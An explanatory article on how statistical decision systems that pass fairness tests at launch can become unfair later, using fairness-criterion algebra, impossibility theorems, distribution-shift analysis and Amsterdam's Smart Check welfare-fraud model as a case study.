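# Can an AI system that passes every stated fairness test at launch become unfair later?

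## What does it mean for a system to pass a fairness check?

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use statistical models to sort people. A model may select welfare applications for an investigator to open, patients who need a scan, or job applicants to interview. It can treat one group worse than another without anybody intending it, so many organisations test their models before launch. They first choose one or more fairness criteria, which are measurable conditions that compare how a system treats two or more groups. They then run the model on data about people whose true outcomes they know. If the gaps between the groups are small enough, the system passes and goes into use.

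A system that passes a fairness check can still become unfair later, because the pass describes one model, one set of data, one list of groups, one choice of criteria and one date. A fairness audit measures a system's outputs against fairness criteria on a given date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls the result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object". Facchini is writing about language models that firms buy as a service, but audit results are dated for any model.

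Organisations mostly treat a passed fairness check as if the result lasted. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports that they typically audit systems for credit, criminal justice or school placement once, at launch, and rarely monitor them afterwards. AIF360 and Fairlearn, two widely used software toolkits for measuring fairness, each produce a report from one evaluation at a single point in time.

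### The counts behind the criteria

Most fairness criteria for a model that gives a yes-or-no answer start from the confusion matrix, a table with four cells. For example, a model might flag welfare applications that are probably incorrect. An incorrect application that the model flags is a true positive (TP), and an incorrect one that it misses is a false negative (FN). A correct application that it flags is a false positive (FP), and a correct one that it does not flag is a true negative (TN). A positive result is bad for the applicant here but usually good in hiring, and this difference causes a fair amount of confusion in the literature.

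Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and that 200 applications in each group really are incorrect. In both groups the model flags 160 of those 200, and it also flags 80 of the 800 correct applications. Each group therefore has 160 true positives, 40 false negatives, 80 false positives and 720 true negatives. The usual measures follow by division, with N for the size of the group:

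| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that truly has the property | (TP + FN) / N | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the system flags | (TP + FP) / N | 24% | 24% |
| True positive rate | Among people who have the property, the share that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Among people who do not have it, the share that the system wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
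| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | FP / N | 8% | 8% |
| Precision | Among flagged people, the share that the system flagged rightly | TP / (TP + FP) | 67% | 67% |

The base rate is a fact about the group. Requiring any one of the other measures to be equal across groups gives a fairness criterion.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) say it is practical because an auditor can compute it without knowing which applications were truly incorrect. Many legal and professional frameworks adopt it for that reason. But because the test ignores this information, a firm could choose carefully among one group's applicants and at random among the other's, and still pass as long as the selection rates matched.

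Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised that objection and proposed equalized odds instead, which requires true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. Among incorrect applications, every group must then have the same chance of being flagged, and the same holds among correct applications. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups. To check equalized odds, the auditor needs reliable knowledge of which applications are really incorrect.

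Equal precision means flags are correct equally often in both groups. An equal false positive share means the same fraction of each group faces a groundless investigation. The city of Amsterdam chose this second criterion for a welfare model, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Calibration applies to models that give a risk and not just a flag. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. For example, the outcome should occur for about 30% of people with a predicted risk of 30%. The fairness version requires this within each group. The model in the example can also meet this requirement. If it gives every flagged applicant a risk of 67% and everyone else a risk of 5%, both figures are right in both groups, since 160 of 240 flagged applications and 40 of 760 unflagged ones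 are incorrect.

The example passes every criterion exactly. Real data almost never come out this evenly, so in practice a system passes if the gap is below some tolerance. Narla applies two conventions: a difference in selection rates below 0.1 (10 percentage points), and a ratio of at least 0.8, which follows the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines. A system can pass one and fail the other. If an employer shortlists 24% of men and 18% of women, the difference of 0.06 passes but the ratio of 0.75 fails.

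### What a full set of passes leaves out

Two groups, two possible predictions and two possible true answers give eight counts. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that these counts determine whether each of the yes-or-no criteria holds. The check therefore can't detect a difference that leaves the counts unchanged. Suppose the 80 wrongly flagged people in group A are of all ages, while the 80 in group B are all under 25. The table would be the same, but among young people with correct applications, those in group B would face a much higher risk of investigation than those in group A.

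An auditor could add a criterion for age, and then another for the next difference they find. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that this process has no end. They treat each criterion as a comparison of the average of some quantity in the two groups. If the groups' data differ in any way, then even if every comparison on a finite list comes out equal, some quantity not on the list will have different averages. This is true even when the groups have equal base rates.

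The theorem guarantees only that some difference remains, and that difference may be one nobody has reason to mind. People have to decide which differences matter. Similarly, Chouldechova (2017) argues in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a system that meets a statistical criterion can still do disproportionate harm, depending on how and where people use it.

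### Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

The example could pass everything because the base rate was 20% in both groups. With unequal base rates that is generally impossible, and a little algebra is enough to see why. Chouldechova derives an equation that ties the measures together within any one group, where p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

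In the example this gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, as it should. If two groups have equal precision and equal true positive rates but different values of p, their false positive rates must also differ. Retraining the system or changing the threshold can't prevent this, because the equation follows from the definitions.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score sold by Northpointe that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe replied that the score had equal precision for both groups. Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. In this group, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. According to the equation, if precision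 and true positive rates were equal, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict in a similar way. A group's selection rate equals its false positive rate plus p times the difference between its true and false positive rates. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different values of p, their selection rates can match only when that difference is zero, which means that the model flags people who have the property no more often than people who do not. In an example from Bargh and colleagues, a hypothetical bank preselects mortgage applicants from two groups, one in which a third would repay on time and one in which a tenth would. The bank picks 30% of the good payers and 30% of the bad payers in each group, which satisfies both criteria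 but is no better than choosing applicants at random.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people who have the predicted property get the same average score in both groups, and that people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups. The result holds whether an algorithm or a human assigns the scores. Smola and Smola show that calibration also rules out demographic parity when base rates differ, because a calibrated score must average to the base rate in each group, so the two groups cannot have the same distribution of scores.

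Because a pass only ever means "within tolerance", the conflict between fairness criteria matters somewhat less than the theorems suggest. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that slightly loosening supposedly incompatible criteria leaves a large set of models that satisfy them all. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly meeting all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two findings are consistent, because a tolerance of 10 points leaves room for a modest difference in base rates, but that room runs out as the difference grows.

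All this concerns a single moment. The classical results take each group's behaviour, and so its base rate, as given and unaffected by the classifier. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) sets out to relax that assumption. But base rates also change over time. If a system met every criterion at launch because two groups had the same base rate, it cannot still meet all of them exactly once those rates diverge, and the operator can at most choose which criteria fail. Even a perfect predictor would then violate demographic parity.

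### Four ways in which "fair" turns into "unfair"

People say that a system "became unfair" about quite different events, and the remedies differ accordingly.

**The population changes.** The model stays the same, but the people it is used on no longer resemble the people in the test data. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the data the system receives in use. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a disease model that behaves fairly in one hospital and unfairly in another that serves a different community. The community around the first hospital can also change. Sometimes a population changes because people react to the system's own decisions.

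**The system may change** when somebody retrains the model, moves the threshold for a flag or switches supplier. Narla describes a hypothetical credit model that passes at launch and is retrained by the lender six months later. Overall accuracy, which the lender tracks on its dashboard, holds steady, but the gap between groups grows past the level that would have blocked the launch. Nobody notices because the gap isn't being measured. When a firm buys a language model as a service, the provider, which builds or supplies the system, may also change the model while the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people, keeps using it under the same name.

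Changes in the population or the system alter what happens to people and produce fairness drift, a change over time in the gap between groups after a system is deployed. The gap can widen or narrow. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found that the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3 within five years, with no documented retraining. Part of that drop may be arithmetic, because the agency was shortlisting fewer people overall and a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when both rates fall.

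**The standard changes.** A court, a regulator or the public may apply a different criterion, a tighter tolerance or a longer list of groups, even if the model, the people and all the counts stay the same. COMPAS passed on precision and failed on false positive rates with the same scores for the same defendants. An agency that had adopted COMPAS because it met the first criterion would have been running an unfair system from the day the agency accepted the second.

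**People learn that the first check was wrong.** The criterion is still appropriate, but the numbers used to test it were bad. The outcomes treated as true may be biased. If past investigators were quicker to mark group B's applications as incorrect, every rate in the table that relies on those labels is biased too, and *Classification* warns that equal error rates against an inadequate target do no good. The test may also have included too few people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises the standard practice of computing one figure per criterion and comparing it with a fixed threshold, because this ignores how unstable such figures are in small groups. In a subgroup of 50 applicants with 10 incorrect applications, catching or missing one of those 10 changes the true positive rate by 10 percentage points, which is the whole of a 0.1 tolerance.

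Repeating the launch test on current data can detect a change in the population or in the system if the new sample includes enough people. It cannot detect a change in the standard, because it still applies the old one. It also won't expose biased labels if the same investigators, with the same habits, decide which new applications were incorrect.

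## Has a system passed its own fairness test and then failed in use?

Yes. The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city found that the model wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background, so it corrected the model and got a good result on a second test. When the model was used on real applications in 2023, the gap between nationalities returned in the opposite direction. The example is limited, though, because the corrected model had passed on nationality but not on everything people later objected to.

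Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles for childcare benefit fraud, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over this in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, follows Smart Check from its design in 2019 to its end. Other agencies had done far less to check for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

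### What the city built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. Smart Check was meant to take over that first reading. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year.

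The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It turned these into a risk score and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided inputs, such as postcodes, that can stand in for ethnicity. They knew this might not be enough. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that a model can still discriminate through inputs that look neutral but correlate with a sensitive characteristic.

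The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned from data about people someone had already found suspicious and from investigators' conclusions about them.

The city chose an equal false positive share as its fairness criterion. The handbook explains that the choice depends on the kind of harm. When a model is used to allocate help, the worst mistake is to miss somebody who needs it, but an investigation is a burden, so the main concern is groundless flags. The city also considered comparing precision, which amounts to comparing how often flags were wrong in each group. It rejected this because it thought precision measured the efficiency of the predictions and showed too little about the overall effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share was also more practical because, unlike the false positive rate, it doesn't depend on how many unflagged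 applications were correct, which a city can't know for sure without investigating them.

The choice had a cost, which shows up in the figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

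On the city's criterion, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely. The ratios differ because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications in this dataset and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. When a smaller share of a group's applications are correct, fewer of its members can be wrongly flagged, so the false positive share for the whole group can look moderate even when members with correct applications face a high risk of being flagged. On precision, the model looked worse for Dutch applicants, because a larger share of their flags were wrong.

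### The first test and the correction

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

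The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do before launch. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than others. Overall, the first model showed more bias against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers did.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, which keeps every record but makes some count more than others during training. Suppose again that there are two groups, A and B, and that the training data hold 1,000 past investigations from each, with 400 of group A's and 600 of group B's marked as worth investigating. A model trained on these data can learn to treat features common in group B as signs that a case is worth investigating. In the standard version of the technique, each of group A's 400 marked cases gets a weight of 1.25 and each of its 600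 unmarked cases a weight of 0.83. Group B's 600 marked cases get 0.83 each and its 400 unmarked cases 1.25. Each group now counts as 500 marked and 500 unmarked cases, so membership of group B no longer predicts a mark, and features that stand in for membership lose some of their influence on the model. Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern, with Western applicants as group A and non-Western applicants as group B. The model still did not use applicants' nationality when it scored them.

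Reweighting balances the labels in the training data but does not directly set the false positive share, so the city had to measure that separately. It found that Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

### What exactly had passed

The city reported the result publicly in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The entry claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics", such as age, country of birth and nationality. This compares the model with caseworkers, so the claim could be true even if the model still had sizeable gaps between groups.

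The city had tried to correct only the gaps by nationality, and the gap for men remained about as large as before. Its spokesperson later confirmed that the city had not examined how the system treated parents. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that among applicants with correct applications, full-time parents had been more likely than others to be flagged even before the reweighting, which then widened the gap. The reweighting also substantially widened the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

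Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials about a similar problem. He said that reweighting by migration background might still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such gaps would be hard to detect.

Before the pilot, the model had passed on nationality but had a known gap against men and an unmeasured gap against parents. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) loosely reports that the model "passed the test phase after some tweaking".

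### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, which reversed the gap the city had set out to remove. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly increased the number of investigations, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers.

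The model passed the earlier test on nationality and later failed on it. It had already treated men and women differently in the earlier test, so the most quoted figure, the 22% for women, is not strictly an example of a pass that became a failure.

Whether either gap counts as a failure depends on the threshold, and according to the city's handbook, none is widely accepted. If an auditor borrowed the four-fifths convention for wrong flags, the first model would fail on Dutch citizenship, with a ratio of 0.77, but the pilot would pass on gender, with 0.82. The city applied a stricter standard. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

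### Why did the gap reverse?

The correction itself could explain the reversal on nationality. The city fitted the correction's weights to old data. If nationality and the model's inputs were less closely linked among the new applicants, the same weights would overcorrect and leave Dutch applicants worse off. This is a poor explanation for the reversal on gender, because the city never adjusted for gender. The corrected model still wrongly flagged more men when the city tested it on the earlier data, but wrongly flagged more women in the pilot. Something other than the weights must have differed between the two tests, even if it was only luck.

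The mix of applicants, or their circumstances, may have changed between the test applications, which dated from 2021 and early 2022, and the 2023 pilot. This is plausible, but the published data can't confirm it or rule it out. The city gave Lighthouse Reports only the four confusion-matrix counts for groups defined by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. Those counts don't show whether the women who applied in 2023 had different assets or housing histories from the women in the test data.

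It is easier to check whether the gap could have arisen by chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same ratio would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Anyone can repeat this calculation with the real counts, which Lighthouse Reports has put online. That would show whether chance is a reasonable explanation, but it wouldn't identify the cause if chance isn't.

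The threshold was almost certainly wrong. More than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on this data gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Suppose exactly half of the training cases were marked, the scores were well calibrated on them, and live applications differed only in the share that was incorrect. If that share was 20%, as in groups A and B, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real risk of about 24%. If it was 7%, the real risk would be about 9%. The model would then send many people to investigators on weak grounds, which fits the rise in investigations.

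Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed the excess of flags but finds the reversed bias harder to explain, and I agree. A low threshold can affect groups unevenly if one of them has more people just above it. But if the city kept the threshold at 0.56 throughout, the threshold alone cannot explain why the same model produced opposite gender gaps on two sets of applications. An auditor would need the individual scores to find out how much the threshold contributed, but privacy law prevented the city from releasing them.

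The remaining possible explanation is the labels, since the city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. Investigators marked more than half of the training cases that way, yet a city official told the journalists that more than half of investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The mark may have been a looser judgement than a proven error, or the figures may cover different periods. The way people judged applications also changed between the tests. In the first, experts re-examined flagged applications as an exercise. In the pilot, according to the Algorithm Register, enforcement staff checked them as part of real casework. If those staff were more willing to clear women or Dutch nationals, more of the flags in these groups would count as wrong, even if the model had behaved as before. Without a second, independent judgement of the same applications,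 nobody can separate a change in the model's errors from a change in how people recorded them.

### Where the accounts disagree

The City of Amsterdam gives a milder account of the pilot in a project overview on its research website. The city reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. This seems to conflict with the journalists' finding, because more flags with the same success rate mean more people wrongly flagged. Either the two accounts rest on different comparisons or one of them is mistaken.

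It is unclear whether the pilot produced any human decisions to compare with the model's, because two accounts conflict. Lighthouse Reports writes in its methodology that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no parallel human decisions. According to the Pulitzer Center's story, a human reviewed each application at the same time. If the methodology is right, any claim that the model beat or matched caseworkers in the pilot relies on figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

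The sources also disagree on dates. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city says it ran from April to August. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in the fall of 2024, but the city's chronology and the journalists' other accounts give November 2023.

The journalists acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the real records and returned totals, so the results depend on the city's honesty and care. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of altered numbers. But the city could not reproduce its own division of the data into training and test sets, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the overall findings were the same. The totals also can't be used to test de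 Zwart's warning about migrant women, because they cover only one characteristic at a time.

### Two readings of the ending

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, which had been its condition. The city council agreed with his decision the following April.

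On one reading, the safeguards worked. The city kept measuring after the model had passed, found a problem within a few months and about 1,600 applications, and gave up the project. If it had relied on the first successful test, it might have run the model for years. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for consultants. Nobody was rejected because of a flag alone, since several employees still had to examine each flagged case.

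Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found the decision harder to accept, because stopping the model meant going back to caseworkers who were biased according to the city's own analysis. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. The published results partly support this objection. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as caseworkers had. No reliable comparison shows whether the model or the caseworkers were worse.

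An advisory council representing benefit recipients had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always considered the existing caseworker system discriminatory too. De Koning wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model, which might have shown whether the reversed gaps were stable. The city instead promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, which it had postponed several times by June 2025.

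## How can an unchanged model become unfair when the people it judges change?

An unchanged model keeps applying the same rule, but most fairness criteria depend on both the rule and the population it judges. A group's selection rate, for example, depends on how the model treats each kind of application and on the mix of applications the group submits. If that mix changes in one group but not in the other, a gap can open between their selection rates even if the model stays the same, as may have happened in Amsterdam.

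Any change in the population affects some fairness criteria differently from others, so an agency that knows what kind of change it faces can often work out which tests its model still passes.

### What can change

Researchers usually divide the data into the model's inputs, the true outcome and the person's group. Barrainkua and colleagues name most kinds of distribution shift after the part that changes.

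In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but people with the same inputs have the same risk as before. If rents rise, for example, more welfare applicants may have several registered addresses, but an applicant with three addresses is still as likely as before to make a mistake on the form.

A label shift is a change in the base rate. During a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but they show the same symptoms as flu patients did the year before, and patients without flu also look the same as before.

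A demographic shift changes the sizes of the groups, as when more women apply for a benefit. This alone cannot create a gap between the groups' rates. If group B in the running example grew from 1,000 applicants to 2,000 and nothing else changed, the model would wrongly flag 160 of its members instead of 80, but every rate would stay the same.

Concept shift occurs when the same inputs come to predict different outcomes, as happened recently with job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely workers' written proposals matched the job posts on Freelancer.com, a platform for one-off digital jobs. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort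 and predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once language models made tailoring almost effortless, it no longer predicted completion among the workers who got the jobs. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that on the same platform, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool was introduced, and employers turned to work histories instead.

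A screening model trained on the older applications would keep rewarding tailored letters. If one group adopted writing tools sooner than another, the model would favour that group for its tailoring, even though tailoring was no longer a useful signal. This group advantage is only a possibility, because the two studies examine how well tailoring works as a signal, not gaps between groups such as men and women.

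*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that changes of this kind are common in tabular data because the tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. Welfare, credit and hiring models mostly use such tables.

### When one group's base rate rises

The model in the running example flags 80% of incorrect applications and 10% of correct ones in both groups. At launch, 200 of each group's 1,000 applications were incorrect. Suppose that the number in group B rises to 400, perhaps because new rules on reporting income are hard to follow in the jobs that B's members tend to have, and that the model's error rates stay where they were. If p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then in each group:

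selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The model still flags 24% of group A. For group B, the formula now gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38, so the model flags 380 people in B against 240 in A. The first term is the share of the group flagged correctly, and the second is the share flagged wrongly. Precision, the first term divided by the total, is 84% in B against 67% in A. False positives make up 6% of group B and 8% of group A.

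Equalized odds still holds exactly, because the example kept the error rates fixed. The other criteria now fail or come close to failing, and they differ on which group is worse off. B is worse off under demographic parity, because its members are 1.6 times as likely to face an investigation, while A is worse off under precision, because a larger share of its flags are wrong. An agency that used Amsterdam's criterion, the false positive share, would also conclude that the model had begun to favour B, even though a person with a correct application has the same 10% risk of being flagged in either group.

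The model is also no longer calibrated for group B. At launch, risk estimates of 67% for flagged applicants and 5% for everyone else were correct in both groups. The true risks in group B are now 84% and 13%.

The formula also shows how far B's base rate can rise before the model fails a test. Each extra percentage point adds 0.7 points to B's selection rate, because the true positive rate is 0.7 higher than the false positive rate. The ratio of selection rates drops below four-fifths once about 286 of B's 1,000 applications are incorrect, and the difference between the selection rates reaches 10 points at about 343. A more accurate model would fail after a smaller rise, because the gap between its true and false positive rates is wider.

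### What the 2026 theorem proves

In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (February 2026), Asiaee and Aryan set out when error rates stay fixed. They allow the group sizes to change, and the base rate to change by a different amount in each group. But they assume that within each group, the incorrect applications have the same distribution of inputs as before, and so do the correct ones.

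The model's output depends only on the inputs and the group. If B's incorrect applications look as they did at launch, the same fraction of them will score above the threshold, however many there are. The same is true of B's correct applications. Each group therefore keeps its true and false positive rates. Any gap in error rates between the groups stays the same, and a model that satisfied equalized odds at launch still satisfies it.

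A change in base rates can, however, break demographic parity and equal precision. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after the change only if the change in base rate, multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, is the same in both groups. In the running example that difference is 0.7 in each group, so A's base rate would also have to rise by 20 points. Otherwise, demographic parity would survive only if the model flagged correct applications as often as incorrect ones.

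Precision depends nonlinearly on the share of applications that are incorrect, so the calculation is easier in odds. At launch, the odds that an application from group B was incorrect were 1 to 4. A flag multiplies those odds by TPR / FPR, which is 8 here, so the odds for a flagged application were 2 to 1, a precision of 67%. After the change, the starting odds are 2 to 3, and the same multiplication gives 16 to 3, a precision of 84%. Precision stays equal between the groups only if their starting odds change by the same factor, which would be a coincidence.

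The experimental results match the algebra. In artificial data with two groups, Asiaee and Aryan varied the base rates from 10% and 70% to 70% and 10%. The gap in error rates stayed at about 0.03, while the gap in selection rates grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. They also resampled a well-known set of US census records, using a model that predicts income and comparing men with women. The gap in selection rates was 0.216 with base rates of 8% and 45%, and still 0.149 with base rates of 20% and 25%. The difference in base rates can explain at most 0.05 of the 0.149. The rest must come from unequal error rates, which, by the theorem, don't change when the base rates do.

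These results mostly confirm the mathematics and provide little evidence about how populations really change. The artificial data was designed to satisfy the assumption. The resampled census records were too, because the resampling changed only the number of people with each outcome in each group.

Repairing demographic parity after such a change can break another fairness criterion. When Asiaee and Aryan reset the thresholds in the artificial data, the gap in selection rates fell from 0.106 to 0.020, but the gap in error rates, which the shift had left small, rose from 0.029 to about 0.15.

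### When new people join an old group

Equalized odds can fail when the correct or incorrect applications within a group start to look different. Suppose a quarter of group B's 600 correct applications now come from seasonal workers with several registered addresses, and the model wrongly flags 30% of those applications. It then wrongly flags 45 of the 150 from seasonal workers and 45 of the other 450, or 90 in all. B's false positive rate has risen from 10% to 15%.

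| Measure | Group A | Group B after the rise in its base rate | Group B with seasonal workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 38% | 41% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| False positive share | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| Precision | 67% | 84% | 78% |

The new arrivals make the model look fairer on two criteria. The gap in the false positive share shrinks from 2 points to 1, and the gap in precision from about 18 points to 11. Yet the model now wrongly flags 30 more people in group B, and seasonal workers with correct applications are three times as likely as everyone else to be wrongly flagged. An agency that tolerates a gap of 10 points in equalized odds would still pass the model.

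The model treats each applicant just as it would have at launch, but a subgroup that was not on the agency's list has changed in size. A change in only the sizes of the listed groups is harmless, but a change in the makeup of one of those groups can make the model fail any of the criteria.

An agency that doesn't know which applications are incorrect could easily misread the change. Asiaee and Aryan prove that, under their assumption, an operator can estimate the new base rates and fairness gaps from unlabelled data. In the simplest version, the model flags 41% of group B, and the agency puts the old error rates into the formula, solves for the base rate, p, and gets 44%. It would attribute the extra flags to a further rise in incorrect applications and conclude that equalized odds still held. But the true base rate was 40%, and the extra flags were mistakes.

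Medical researchers have known for decades that a test's error rates depend on who takes it. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, as diabetes is by blood glucose. Tests make most of their mistakes on people near the cut-off, so the error rates depend on how many people are near it. In one of their simulations, 20% of people had the disease, and the test caught 85% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy. In another, 20% again had the disease, but the sick and the healthy were further apart on the scale, and the test caught 98% of the sick and wrongly flagged 1% of the healthy.

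If group B's base rate rises because everyone's finances have become a little more irregular, many correct applications will also move towards the borderline, and the false positive rate will rise. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which each extra percentage point of base rate went with a rise of 0.1 to 0.5 points in the false positive rate. If welfare applications behaved like medical tests, which nobody has shown, the 20-point rise in group B's base rate would raise its false positive rate from 10% to between 12% and 20%. The theorem's assumption is more believable when the extra cases closely resemble the old ones and the rest of the group has not changed.

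### Which criterion survives which change

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions under which a fairness gap stays the same on new data. The gap in selection rates stays the same if the distribution of inputs within each group does, even if the outcomes change. The gap in error rates stays the same if the distribution of inputs is unchanged among people in the same group with the same outcome, the condition Asiaee and Aryan assume.

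Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, study differences between groups at one moment, but their reasoning also applies to groups that grow apart over time. If two groups differ only in how common each input is, and the same inputs carry the same risk in both, the best possible predictor from those inputs is calibrated in each group but generally has different error rates. In the simple cases they study, equal error rates are guaranteed only when the groups differ solely in their base rates and the model ignores group membership.

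Put together, these results give a rough guide:

| What changes within a group | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate, as in the 2026 theorem | Can fail | Holds | Can fail |
| The inputs, with the same risk for the same inputs | Can fail | Can fail | Holds if the model's risk is right for every combination of inputs |
| The link between inputs and outcomes, with the same inputs | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |

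Each fairness criterion fails under a different change, so an agency can't protect itself by choosing the most robust one. Demographic parity can still be met even after a change that makes the model useless. If tailored letters stop predicting good work but every group goes on writing them as before, the shortlisting rates stay equal while the choice between applicants becomes arbitrary.

Pfohl and colleagues also warn against reading too much into unequal error rates, since even the best predictor generally has them when the groups differ. A new gap in error rates does not prove that the model has become worse at predicting. This does not excuse the gap, because the people in one group still bear the extra errors.

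### When a fairness correction goes out of date

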